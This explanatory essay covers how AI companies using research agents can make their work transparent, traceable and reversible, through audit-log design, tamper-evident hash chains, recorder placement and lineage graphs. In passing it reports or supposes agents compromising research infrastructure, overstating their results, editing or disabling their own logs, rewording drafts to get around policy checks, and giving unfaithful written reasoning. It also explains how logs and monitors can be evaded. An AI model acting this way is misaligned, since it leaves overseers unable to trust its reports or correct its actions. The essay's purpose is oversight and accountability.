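# Transparency, reversibility and traceability as design requirements for AI research and development

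## What transparency, traceability and reversibility require of AI research

An organisation can build transparency, traceability and reversibility into the way it works. In AI research and development, transparency means that the right people can see how engineers made a model and what it has done. Traceability means that anyone can follow a result back to its causes, and reversibility means that anyone can undo a mistake. Accountants, aircraft makers and database engineers have worked with versions of all three for decades. AI companies now have a particular reason to care about them because they have begun to hand much of their research to AI agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. An agent often works faster than a colleague can read, and its changes may end up in the next model.

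### From data to release

To build a large AI model, engineers first collect text, code and images, filter out what they do not want, and store the rest as datasets. They also write the programs that filter the data, train the model and test it. In a training run, a cluster of chips processes the data, often for weeks, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. At intervals the run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that engineers can return to if something breaks. A long first run on general material usually comes before fine-tuning, which consists of shorter runs on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Staff then evaluate the model by testing its abilities and checking for dangerous behaviour. After that, the company may have its own staff and agents use the model internally before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it.

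In practice, these stages form a loop. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from an expert workshop in July 2025 that AI companies often use new models internally to advance their research before releasing them. One model's work thus becomes code and data for its successor. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, attempts to list the tasks that make up AI research and sorts more than sixty of them into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). It rejects sorting by stage of training because a task such as writing code for experiments turns up at several stages. Stages are more useful for tracing a fault, though, because each one leaves behind an object that a record can be attached to, such as a dataset, a code change, a checkpoint or a test score.

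Agents are now active at most of these points. Anthropic says in its filing for a stock-market listing that its Claude models write code and check it, carry out experiments, produce and prepare data for training, and handle some of the testing and safety auditing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a company essay of June 2026, describes a case from the training stage in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster, and Claude changed one environment setting after another on live research infrastructure until it had isolated the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, where the company would have expected two to three days.

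For now, people still set strategy and decide on releases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes growing use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, while high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI's staff still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### How much of the work agents do

Most of the available numbers come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in its filing that Claude made more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In its June essay, it had put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or give the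 share of generated code that reaches production without human editing. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

The share of code written by AI overstates how much of the research as a whole AI does on its own. On Epoch AI's scale of automation, which goes from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement), Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At that level the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and a human supervises. The company placed none of the measured work at level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Similarly, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (a measure of running time, not useful output) for every human workday,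 but that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has provided one outside check. It studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found that human researchers were still in control. The estimate is highly uncertain; Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher, around twelve times in informal polls, but deserve less weight. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026)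 had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and its own past research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even on the cautious reading, the person responsible for a piece of research is increasingly not the one who carried it out. Engineers direct and review the work. A second Claude reads proposed code changes before they merge, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what agents produce. Research groups have always relied on somebody remembering why a setting has its value, and people are less likely to remember if none of them typed it in. Anthropic quotes one employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

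### The three definitions

**Transparency** means that the named people or bodies entitled to see how a company built an AI system, and what the system did, can see both. Some definitions are looser. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a documentation guide from a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, describes transparency as making a system's properties, purpose and origin clear to users, practitioners and others whom it affects. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found no common definition; the documents differed on what information to give and to whom. Naming the audience removes much of the vagueness. It also allows for transparency without publication, since a safety team, an auditor and the general public can be entitled to see different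 things.

**Traceability** means that someone can use records to trace a model, result or action back to the data, code, instructions and decisions that produced it. The records must include instructions because an agent's behaviour depends on what someone asks it to do as well as on the program it runs in. They must also include decisions, since data and code alone do not show who approved their use.

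**Reversibility** means that someone with the authority to undo an action can restore the state before it, at a known cost and within a known time. If the cost and time didn't have to be known, almost anything would qualify. A company can in principle retrain a model from scratch, for example, but nobody can plan around that without knowing whether it would take a week or half a year.

A company can have any one of these without another:

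| What holds | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Reversibility | An agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address. The log contains every step, and the recipient has read the file. |
| Reversibility | Traceability | A model begins to give strange answers. Engineers return to last week's checkpoint and the trouble stops, but nobody can work out which change caused it. |
| Traceability | Transparency | A complete history of every model sits in a database that the company's own safety team cannot open. |
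| Transparency | Traceability | An auditor may open every file, but no record connects a dataset with the script that filtered it. |
| Reversibility | Transparency | A team restores a deleted dataset overnight and tells none of the people entitled to know. |
| Transparency | Reversibility | A safety team watches live as an agent overwrites the only copy of some test results. |

METR's study of Anthropic shows that research can be fairly transparent to an evaluator and much less so to everyone else. METR had access to staff, information on training and computing capacity, and results from unreleased models, but Anthropic could redact non-public material from the published report. Diario Popular reported that, by METR's own account, the company removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful in support of its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. Anthropic's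 reason was that the details could help other developers. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the public was entitled to see, which nobody had settled beforehand in a way that bound the company.

### Four neighbouring ideas

Explainability concerns why a model gave a particular output, such as which features of a medical image led it to report a tumour, while traceability concerns where the model came from. Policy documents often use the two words interchangeably, as Genovesi and colleagues observe, but a company can trace every file used to train a model and still be unable to explain any of its outputs. This is normal for modern systems because they learn correlations from data, without a programmer specifying them. Partnership on AI sensibly concludes that opacity inside the model makes transparency about the process around it more important.

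Reproducibility means that someone can repeat the work and get the same result. CORE-Bench, a test that Anthropic cites in its essay, gives an AI model the code and data behind a published paper and has it rerun everything. AI systems reproduced roughly 20% of the results in 2024 and achieved near-perfect scores fifteen months later. A successful rerun shows that the code and data are enough to produce the result, but not who chose the data or what they discarded. Even a good trace doesn't guarantee a successful rerun, because a large training run is often too expensive to repeat, and tiny differences in the order of calculations across thousands of chips can produce different weights.

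Monitoring happens at the time of the action or soon after. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action by the agents on its most-used internal platform before execution. About 30,000 of these agents were running at any one time in August 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or upwards of 21,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and passes about fifty cases a week to humans. These volumes are impressive, though again self-reported. But a monitor has to judge an action on what is visible in the few seconds it has, so traceability is needed for the actions that it let through and that looked harmless until later.

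A company may be able to interrupt a system reliably and still have no means of undoing what the system has done. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, and later restored it with heavier restrictions. Such a shutdown prevents further actions, but it does not restore a deleted file or remove a bad document from a dataset.

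### Engineering for accountability

The idea that a computer system can be built so that somebody can answer for it is older than research agents. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), Joanna Bryson argued, contrary to a widely held view, that people can be held accountable for AI even though it is complex, learns and has some autonomy. Banks and governments also consist of autonomous learners, she argued, whose brains are far more inscrutable than any machine that people deliberately build and maintain, yet societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping accounts and logs of who does what and why. In her view, software developers can and should do the same by logging who writes which code, when and why, and which software libraries, data libraries and hardware they use. She held that developers should be liable for damage unless they can prove this kind of diligence,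 and that the AI system itself should never count as the responsible party, since legal penalties work on people who can suffer a loss.

Bryson's best evidence came from driverless cars. After every fatal accident, she wrote, the world had known within a week what the car perceived, how it interpreted the signals and why it acted as it did. This shows that complexity is no excuse for missing records, but it is less clear how far the example applies to AI research. Investigators know immediately that a car has crashed, and when and where, whereas a flaw in training data can surface weeks later in a different model, after thousands of agents have worked in between. It has also become harder to record "by whom" a change was made, as Bryson proposed. If Claude wrote the change, an engineer set the goal and another instance of Claude did the first review, a log with a single name in it meets the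 letter of her proposal but does little to serve its purpose.

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which included transparency and accountability among seven requirements. Sara Colantonio explains in the reference entry *Traceability* that the group treated traceability as one of the main means to transparency. She defines traceability broadly, as complete and clear documentation of the data, processes, artefacts and actors across a model's whole life. Her definition includes reproducibility and the monitoring of a model after deployment, which are easier to test separately. She also calls traceability the technological means of guaranteeing accountability and auditability. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation can be made to answer for what happened. Auditability, which has five conditions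 of its own, means that a system leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge later whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. Reversibility does not have its own heading among the seven requirements, and the engineering methods for it come mostly from databases, backups and version control.

Two later papers brought the principle closer to daily work. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, 2020) proposed an internal audit that runs alongside development, with documents from each stage making up the audit report. Such an audit can begin before release, when a company can still change course. Its weakness is that the auditors work for the organisation they audit. *Outlining Traceability* (Joshua Kroll, 2021) derived software requirements from the principle as stated in various policy documents, compared them with the tools engineers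 had, and found gaps. For Kroll, traceability covers how people created a system and for what purpose, as well as how it works.

### Why a requirement differs from a principle

Partnership on AI cites a survey of fifty statements of AI principles, 47 of which explicitly mention transparency, and adds that organisations still have to turn such principles into processes and practical requirements. A design requirement states a condition that a particular system either meets or does not. For traceability, a company could require that, for any model in internal use, an engineer who did not build it can list within a day the datasets, code version, instructions to agents and approvals behind it. Someone can test this by picking a model at random and asking such an engineer for the list. For reversibility, a team can delete a spare copy of a dataset and time the recovery. For transparency, a reviewer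 can try to open the records without help from the group under review. If the reviewer's password does not work, the system fails the requirement, whatever values the company has published.

The requirement also has to apply from the start. Partnership on AI says teams can document a system after the fact, but warns that some information may be irretrievably lost by then. An agent's instructions could easily be lost this way, since they may exist only in a session that nobody saved.

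A company may write tests it knows it can pass. A successful drill with a dataset is also no evidence about actions that reach the outside world. And a system can meet all three requirements even if the people entitled to see its records never look at them. But a test gives people something definite to argue about, and a regulator or customer can ask to see the result.

### An invented case

The following company and its agent are fictional, but each step resembles work that agents already do.

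- **Day 0.** An agent with the job of preparing training data loosens a filter, so that documents pass which the filter used to reject. To free up space, it deletes a cached dataset. It then posts an excerpt of the company's code on a public forum while seeking help with an error.
- **Day 2.** A fine-tuning run starts on the filtered data.
- **Day 5.** The resulting model, A, enters internal use.
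- **Day 9.** Outputs of model A enter the training data of another model, B.
- **Day 20.** An engineer finds the fault in the filter.

None of this requires malice or even a badly behaved model, since the agent may have been following instructions to get more data through by the evening. Its three actions leave quite different problems. Changing the filter back takes a minute but does nothing about the documents that have already passed. The company may be able to rebuild the cached dataset if the sources and the code that produced it still exist. It can ask the forum to remove the post, but people will still have the copies they made of the excerpt.

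The detection delay, the time between a fault and its discovery, is twenty days. Staff and agents have been using model A for fifteen of those days, perhaps to write code that has no obvious connection with the filter. Model A's outputs have been in model B's training data for eleven days. The engineer who finds the fault on day 20 is looking at one line in a configuration file and may not know that model B exists.

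## Deciding what to record and protecting the record

On day 20, the engineer needs to know when the line in the configuration file changed, which agent changed it, what instructions that agent had been given, and which documents went through the filter after the change. The engineer can find the answers in an audit log, a time-ordered record of actions that others can check later, only if its designers planned for those questions, because nobody can add a field to an entry from three weeks ago. Designers therefore do best to start with the questions an investigator would ask and then choose the fields needed to answer them.

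| Question on day 20 | Field in the log | Entry for the filter change on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action, with its full arguments | Edit to the filter file; quality threshold lowered from 0.7 to 0.4 |
| When? | Time and sequence number | 14:02; entry 1 |
| Who acted? | Agent's identifier, model version, software version | Data agent 12, with both versions |
| On whose behalf? | Person and instruction | An engineer's request for more data by the evening |
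| Who allowed it? | Approval, and what it covered | None |
| Under which rule? | Policy and its version | Data policy, version 3 |
| What did it touch? | Fingerprints of files before and after | Two codes, one for each version of the file |
| Did it work? | Result, including failed attempts | Succeeded on the second try |
| What else belongs to this job? | An identifier shared with other logs | Job 881 |

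The "None" in the approval row shows that the change had no approval. Without an approval field in the log, the engineer could not tell an unapproved change from one whose approval nobody had written down.

An action's arguments, the details that determine its effect, are the easiest thing to leave out of a record. An entry stating that the agent edited a file is nearly useless without the old and new values. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points to this gap in a draft standard for agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action that the agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

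### Approvals, waivers and identities

The record should cover people's decisions about data and models as well as an agent's actions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) starts from imagined incidents, including one in which a bank's AI assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which model version customers were using, which prompts and rollout settings were active, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and nobody can put it in order.

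Their remedy is a single audit trail that records decisions alongside technical events. For a newly trained model, it would contain the source and licence of each part of the training data, the filtering policy, the dataset versions, enough of the training configuration to repeat the run, and the evaluations that justified release. It would also contain the approval to start the run and any waivers, which permit someone to set a rule aside in a particular case. Companies can easily lose track of waivers because nothing technical happens when a manager grants one. An investigator who finds a forbidden data source in a training set needs to know whether somebody broke the rule or had permission to ignore it.

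This trail records the stages of a model's life but not an agent's individual steps. It would show that the fine-tuning run on day 2 used a new version of the dataset, but the agent's edit to the filter would appear only in a log of tool calls, the requests an agent makes to its tools. A company that uses research agents needs both logs, with shared identifiers so that people can match entries between them. The lineage graph, which connects datasets, code and models, depends on the same identifiers.

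Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest a shorter minimum record for agents: changes of state (such as starting, escalating or stopping), activity, decisions and escalations, and human interventions. They also want the system to store an agent's objectives, permissions and configuration when the agent starts. This is sensible because judging whether an agent exceeded its permissions requires knowing what they were at the time. They have not tested their conceptual framework on a working system.

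When a company runs 30,000 agents at a time, its logs need to identify the specific agent that took each action, so a name such as "Claude" is not enough. Current guidance recommends giving each agent a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that cover only specified permissions, expire after a set time and do not work if passed to another agent. An agent should also act explicitly on behalf of a person and never log in as that person, so that the log can distinguish the person's actions from the agent's. Its credentials should be checked again whenever the underlying model is fine-tuned, because the agent may then behave differently under the same name. Some agents exist for only a few minutes and others keep running after the session in which somebody authorised them, so companies have to decide in advance when each credential expires. Some of these measures are already in use. OpenAI's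 ChatGPT agent, for example, cryptographically signs its outgoing web requests so that the receiving site can verify that they came from it.

Under the same guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that distributes the work should keep the agents' logs consistent with one another. The logs also need protection, because they accumulate passwords, private data and other material that an attacker would want.

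Even correct identifiers can mislead. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) gives the example of a version number that goes up with every edit to a text, even when the system's declared rule treats the edited text as the same thing. An engineer who searches for every model trained on version 14 of a dataset could then miss one trained on version 15, though the two versions differ only by a corrected typo.

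### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) judges a log by what an auditor must be able to state at the end of an audit. A defensible verdict, in this account, covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a given rule, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part of the verdict requires its own condition, and each condition has two measures.

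| Condition | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases (such as retries, approvals and handovers) that the record shows | Amount of activity in the missing phases, in steps or time |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record | Time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it |
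| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them | Average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | Time it takes to verify the whole record |

Coverage and fidelity detect different faults. Suppose the log from day 0 contains all three of the agent's actions but only two of the five fields needed to reconstruct each one. Its coverage is 3/3, or 100%, and its fidelity is 2/5, or 40%. A log with a full entry for the filter change but nothing about the deletion or the forum post would have 33% coverage and 100% fidelity. Averaging the two measures would hide which fault each log has.

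Lifecycle coverage concerns the order and context of actions. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits an earlier draft that a policy check had blocked, after which the agent changed the wording and a person approved the second version. Without a record of that phase, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the check. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish a phase that never took place from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers at the beginning and end of each phase would help.

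Time to detection ends when the record is sufficient to establish the violation, even if nobody has looked at it. With a good log, the fault in the filter could have been detectable within seconds on day 0, but the detection delay would still have been twenty days.

Integrity level 0 means the record has no protection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry also contains a code that depends on the previous entry, and level 3 adds digital signatures. A system counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on each of seven measures, which are both measures for actions, both for phases, and the main measure for each remaining condition. The operator chooses the thresholds, and Nian and colleagues offer no empirical guidance on where to set them. A company that calls its agents auditable in this sense therefore tells us little unless it also publishes its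 thresholds.

### What one missing field does

In Nian and colleagues' method, an auditor who checks a rule against a record can reach one of three conclusions: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. The method covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule requires judgement about meaning.

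The third outcome leads to their one formal proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and let R be the set of all fields that the log contains about the relevant steps. An auditor can decide the rule only if F is a subset of R. The proof is that if a field in F is missing from every relevant step, F is not a subset of R and the rule is undecidable. They acknowledge that the result is not deep.

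If the log has no approval field, the company cannot check any rule about approvals, and ten million more entries without the field will not help. Adding the field on day 21 lets the company check such rules only from that day on. The proposition uses "needs" in a strict sense, however. Suppose a rule says that an agent may send a file only inside the company and only with approval. An outside address is enough to prove a violation, even if the log records nothing about approvals, but proving compliance requires both fields. In practice, a missing field more often prevents a company from proving that it complied than it prevents an auditor from finding a violation.

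Zhao builds this asymmetry into a procedure for checking broader claims, such as "a person approves every external email". The claim must first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. One proven exception then contradicts the claim, while support requires evidence about every such email.

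In Zhao's constructed example, a firm's agent, its authorisation server and its mail gateway each keep a separate record of a month's emails:

- For one email, all three records agree. A person approved that recipient and that attachment three seconds before the agent sent it.
- For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation that a user clicked in the chat window, but the server has no matching permission. This email contradicts the claim for the whole month, provided that the server's log is complete.
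- A third is undecidable, because the agent's entry lacks the identifier that would link it to other records and the firm lost that hour of the server's log in a storage migration.

An AI company could treat "a person approves every large training run" in the same way. It would have to define "large" and then compare the approvals with the cluster's own list of jobs. Each approval would also have to specify which run it covers, since a general "go ahead" in a chat window could apply to almost anything.

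Some evidence suggests that ordinary agent software is far from ready for this. Nian and colleagues report scanning six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a program that searches code for security faults without running it. The scan produced 617 findings, of which 269 were critical and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that a system with such faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

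I would not put much weight on the figure of 617.

Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as probable false alarms. Security faults are also only an indirect sign of poor records, and the companies that train the largest models may keep internal logs that a scan of public code would miss.

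### Where to put the recorder

Suppose the agent deleted the cached dataset on day 0 by running a cleanup script. Where the company put the recorder determines what the log contains about the deletion.

A recorder inside the agent's own program can capture the most context, including the instruction, the model's plan and the reason the model gave for needing the space. But it captures only what the program reports about itself. The record becomes unreliable if the program crashes, has a bug or an attacker takes control of it, and an agent with permission to edit its own software could switch the recorder off.

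A separate layer between the agent and its tools receives each request before the tool acts on it. It would record the command that started the script, with its arguments, and could hold the command until a person approved it. Nian and colleagues tested such a layer, called Aegis, which allows a request, blocks it or passes it to a human. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless requests, although 48 known attacks are a small test and the researchers had built the tool themselves. Over 1,000 consecutive requests it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the delay is little reason to do without such a layer. Aegis also produced signed records as it ran, but it recorded which agent made a request more reliably than it recorded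 the chain of people and agents behind the request. A layer of this kind also cannot monitor what a script does once it has started.

The operating system does have that view, because a program must go through it to delete a file or open a network connection. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a recorder based on eBPF, a facility for running small, verified programs inside the core of the operating system. It captures system calls and intercepts the agent's encrypted traffic, so an investigator can connect low-level events with what the agent was trying to do. In the example, it would list each file the script deleted, but without the intercepted traffic this would be a very long list with no explanation. A recorder on one machine misses whatever the agent starts on another, which limits its use in a company that trains models on large clusters.

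For research agents, the layer in front of the tools is probably the best place to start recording, because it receives the arguments of each tool call and can refuse a request. The company can then use the operating system or the network gateway to check whether anything bypassed that layer. A recorder inside the agent's program is still useful for context, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

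### Why the agent should not keep its own log

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source research assistant that keeps two records of the same work. The agent writes a lab notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The application watches the agent's actions and separately logs which tool ran, with which inputs, under which model, and which files it read or changed. The agent has no tool for writing to this log.

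The separation is there because agents exaggerate. In an earlier benchmark of nine leading models by the same group, the most common failure was claiming more than the work supported, which occurred in 31.4% of assessments. A model that overstates its results in a report may well overstate them in a log too, and the log would then seem to confirm the report.

The notebook is still useful because it contains the agent's stated reasons and can link an observation to the hypothesis it supports or refutes. When the agent corrects an entry, the old one remains, struck through. Parts of the notebook can be checked against the second log, which stores a fingerprint of each file (a short code that changes if the contents change). If the agent cites a figure as support for its conclusion and later regenerates the figure, the application marks the citation as out of date.

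The application also labels each connection between an action and a file by the evidence for it. "Observed" means that the application detected the tool naming the file, or found the change by comparing the folder before and after a command. "Inferred" means that a neighbouring action could have caused the change, and "declared" means that the model's statement is the only evidence. The application never upgrades a declared connection to an observed one. An investigator would want the same labels in any log, since an entry that mixes observation with the agent's own account looks more certain than it is.

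The separation does not stop the agent from editing the second log, which is a plain text file in the project folder. The agent has no dedicated tool for editing it, but can run shell commands with all the user's permissions. The paper's title calls the notebook hash-chained, but its description of the log mentions file fingerprints and added lines, but no code linking each line to the one before. The log also omits software versions and work on remote machines. An AI company would need to keep its log on a separate system, under an account that neither the agent nor the team using it can write to directly.

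Brueckner and colleagues report that their assistant earned 64.5% of the available points for how well others could reproduce and trace its work, against 38.3% and 26.0% for two commercial platforms. However, they ran the comparison themselves, and it scored the delivered files, not the separate log.

### A hash chain in three entries

Moving the log elsewhere keeps the agent out, but somebody still administers the other system. A hash chain makes that person's later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always give the same code, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. For each new entry eᵢ, the recorder calculates

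hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

so that each code depends on the new entry and on the code before it. The chain for day 0 might look like this, with invented four-character codes in place of the 64 characters that the common function SHA-256 produces:

| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 14:02, agent 12 lowers the filter threshold | h₀ = 0000 | h₁ = 7c1e |
| e₂ | 15:40, agent 12 deletes the cached dataset | h₁ = 7c1e | h₂ = b905 |
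| e₃ | 16:15, agent 12 posts a code excerpt on a forum | h₂ = b905 | h₃ = 3fa2 |

Suppose an administrator tries to hide the deletion by changing "deletes" to "moves" in e₂. Anyone who checks the chain from 0000 still gets 7c1e for the first entry, but no longer gets b905 for the second. The administrator can replace b905 with the new code, but e₃ still contains b905 as its previous code, so the break appears there. Removing e₂ or swapping two entries causes similar breaks. The authorisation system for agents in *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds sequence numbers and a checking program that reports the first break and whether it comes from a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous code or altered content.

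A chain of this kind misses several things:

- **A complete rewrite.** The administrator can change e₂ and recalculate every code after it. The new chain is perfectly consistent, and only someone who remembers that the last code used to be 3fa2 can tell.
- **A missing end.** If the administrator removes e₃, the first two entries still form a valid chain.
- **Events that never entered the log.** If the recorder was off at 16:15, there is no third entry and nothing to break.
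- **Entries that were false from the start.** The function gives a code to a lie as readily as to the truth.

Digital signatures help with the first of these. The recorder signs each entry or the latest code with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the private key cannot rewrite the log convincingly, but whoever holds the key can still change the history and sign all of it again. The four-level scale in *Auditable Agents* stops at signatures, so a log can get the top mark even if its operator holds the key and could rewrite it. A signature also protects the log only from the time it is added. One added on day 20 does not show whether the log was changed before then.

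To guard against a dishonest key holder, the company needs to keep some evidence outside its own control. It can send the latest code and the number of entries to an outside party at regular intervals, which engineers call anchoring. If an outside evaluator holds "three entries, 3fa2", neither a rewritten chain nor one with only two entries will match. If the company does this every hour, a dishonest insider has at most an hour to change an entry unnoticed. The outside party receives only a code and a number, so the company does not have to reveal its research. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using a blockchain and discusses older alternatives, such as trusted timestamps. The choice of technology matters less than who controls it, because a second database run by the same administrator would add very little protection.

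The mathematics cannot recover an event that the recorder missed. The only check on completeness is a second record that the agent doesn't write, and Zhao recommends comparing the two in both directions. If the company's network gateway recorded a message to the forum at 16:15 and the agent's log did not, the log is incomplete. If the log contains a post that never reached the gateway, either the entry is false or the agent has found another route out of the network. The comparison cannot reveal an event missing from both records, so all outgoing traffic has to pass through the gateway.

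The design in *aiAuthZ* also lets the operator delete sensitive content without breaking the chain, because the chained code covers a fingerprint of the content. This eases the conflict between long retention and privacy, although investigators lose whatever the operator deletes.

### Proving one entry in a million

A company may want to show an outsider one entry without handing over the rest, but a simple chain makes this difficult. To confirm that entry 400,000 in a log of a million leads to the anchored code, the outsider would need all 600,000 later entries.

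A Merkle tree solves the problem by combining the codes in pairs. The recorder calculates a code for every entry, then combines the codes for entries 1 and 2 into a new code, those for entries 3 and 4 into another, and so on. It keeps combining the resulting codes in pairs until only one, the root, remains, and the company anchors that.

In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three codes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The outsider calculates the code for entry 3, combines it with each of the three in turn and compares the result with the root. If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the company anchored it. The outsider learns nothing about what the other entries contain.

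Each doubling of the log adds one code to the proof, so proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 codes. SHA-256 codes are 32 bytes each, which makes the proof about 640 bytes. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses the same structure. Like the chain, the proof cannot show that the log is complete.

### When the log is gone

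When someone copies an agent's output into a report or a ticket, the text is often separated from the log that records which agent wrote it. The third study in *Auditable Agents* tested whether an investigator could recover some of this information from the text alone. The method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly alter each agent's choice of words as it writes. An auditor with the key can later look for the resulting statistical patterns to estimate which agent wrote which passage.

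The researchers tested this method on groups of four to six agents in three arrangements. It attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens, the small units of text that models produce, to the right agent. It was also fairly good at finding where one agent's contribution ended and the next began. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, correct attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. That was still better than competing methods, which reached at most 4.2%, but a method that is wrong about more than three-quarters of tokens is too unreliable to use for assigning blame.

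The company also has to build the patterns into the agents' writing before anything goes wrong. The method cannot show whether an agent followed a rule, and it would not help with a deleted dataset, which leaves no text to examine. Nian and colleagues regard it as a supplement to proper logging. All three of their studies used tools that members of the group had developed. Their results suggest that the individual parts are feasible, but they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system, so whether the parts together produce a reliable verdict is untested.

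### Is a model's written reasoning evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies can store this text. It is tempting material for an investigator because it may explain why an agent acted, which a list of file operations would not. On day 0, for example, the agent might have written that the filter was rejecting too many useful documents and that a lower threshold would meet the evening's target.

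The explanation a model gives may not be the real one. Brueckner and colleagues partly base their case for a separate log on studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models' accounts of their own reasoning proved unreliable. Findings from 2026 suggest that written reasoning is becoming harder to use for monitoring as models develop, so a company shouldn't plan on this evidence getting better with the next model.

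The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. If a separate recorder captured it at the time, the log shows that the model wrote it before acting, though not that it describes why the model acted. The reasoning is most useful as a lead. If the agent wrote that an engineer had asked for a lower threshold, the investigator can look for that request in the instruction log, and finding it would independently support the explanation. A written plan to avoid a check deserves attention even if the agent never carried it out. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence, because a model can do something harmful without writing down an intention to do it.

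Human approvals have a similar limit. A signed permission can prove that an engineer's account approved a particular change at 14:01, but according to Zhao, no record can show what the approver understood. The log entry would be the same whether the engineer had studied the new threshold's effect on the data or just clicked a button between two meetings.

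## Tracing a model back to its data, code and decisions

An engineer could read a complete, intact audit log entry for the day 0 filter change and still not learn that model B exists, because nobody had thought of model B when the recorder wrote the entry. Tracing the filter to model B requires records of which files each step read and wrote. Together, these records form the lineage graph.

### Artefacts, activities and responsible parties

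The standard vocabulary for such graphs is *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. It has three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset or a checkpoint. An activity, such as a training run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software. This meaning of "agent" is wider than "an AI model with tools", so "responsible party" is less ambiguous here.

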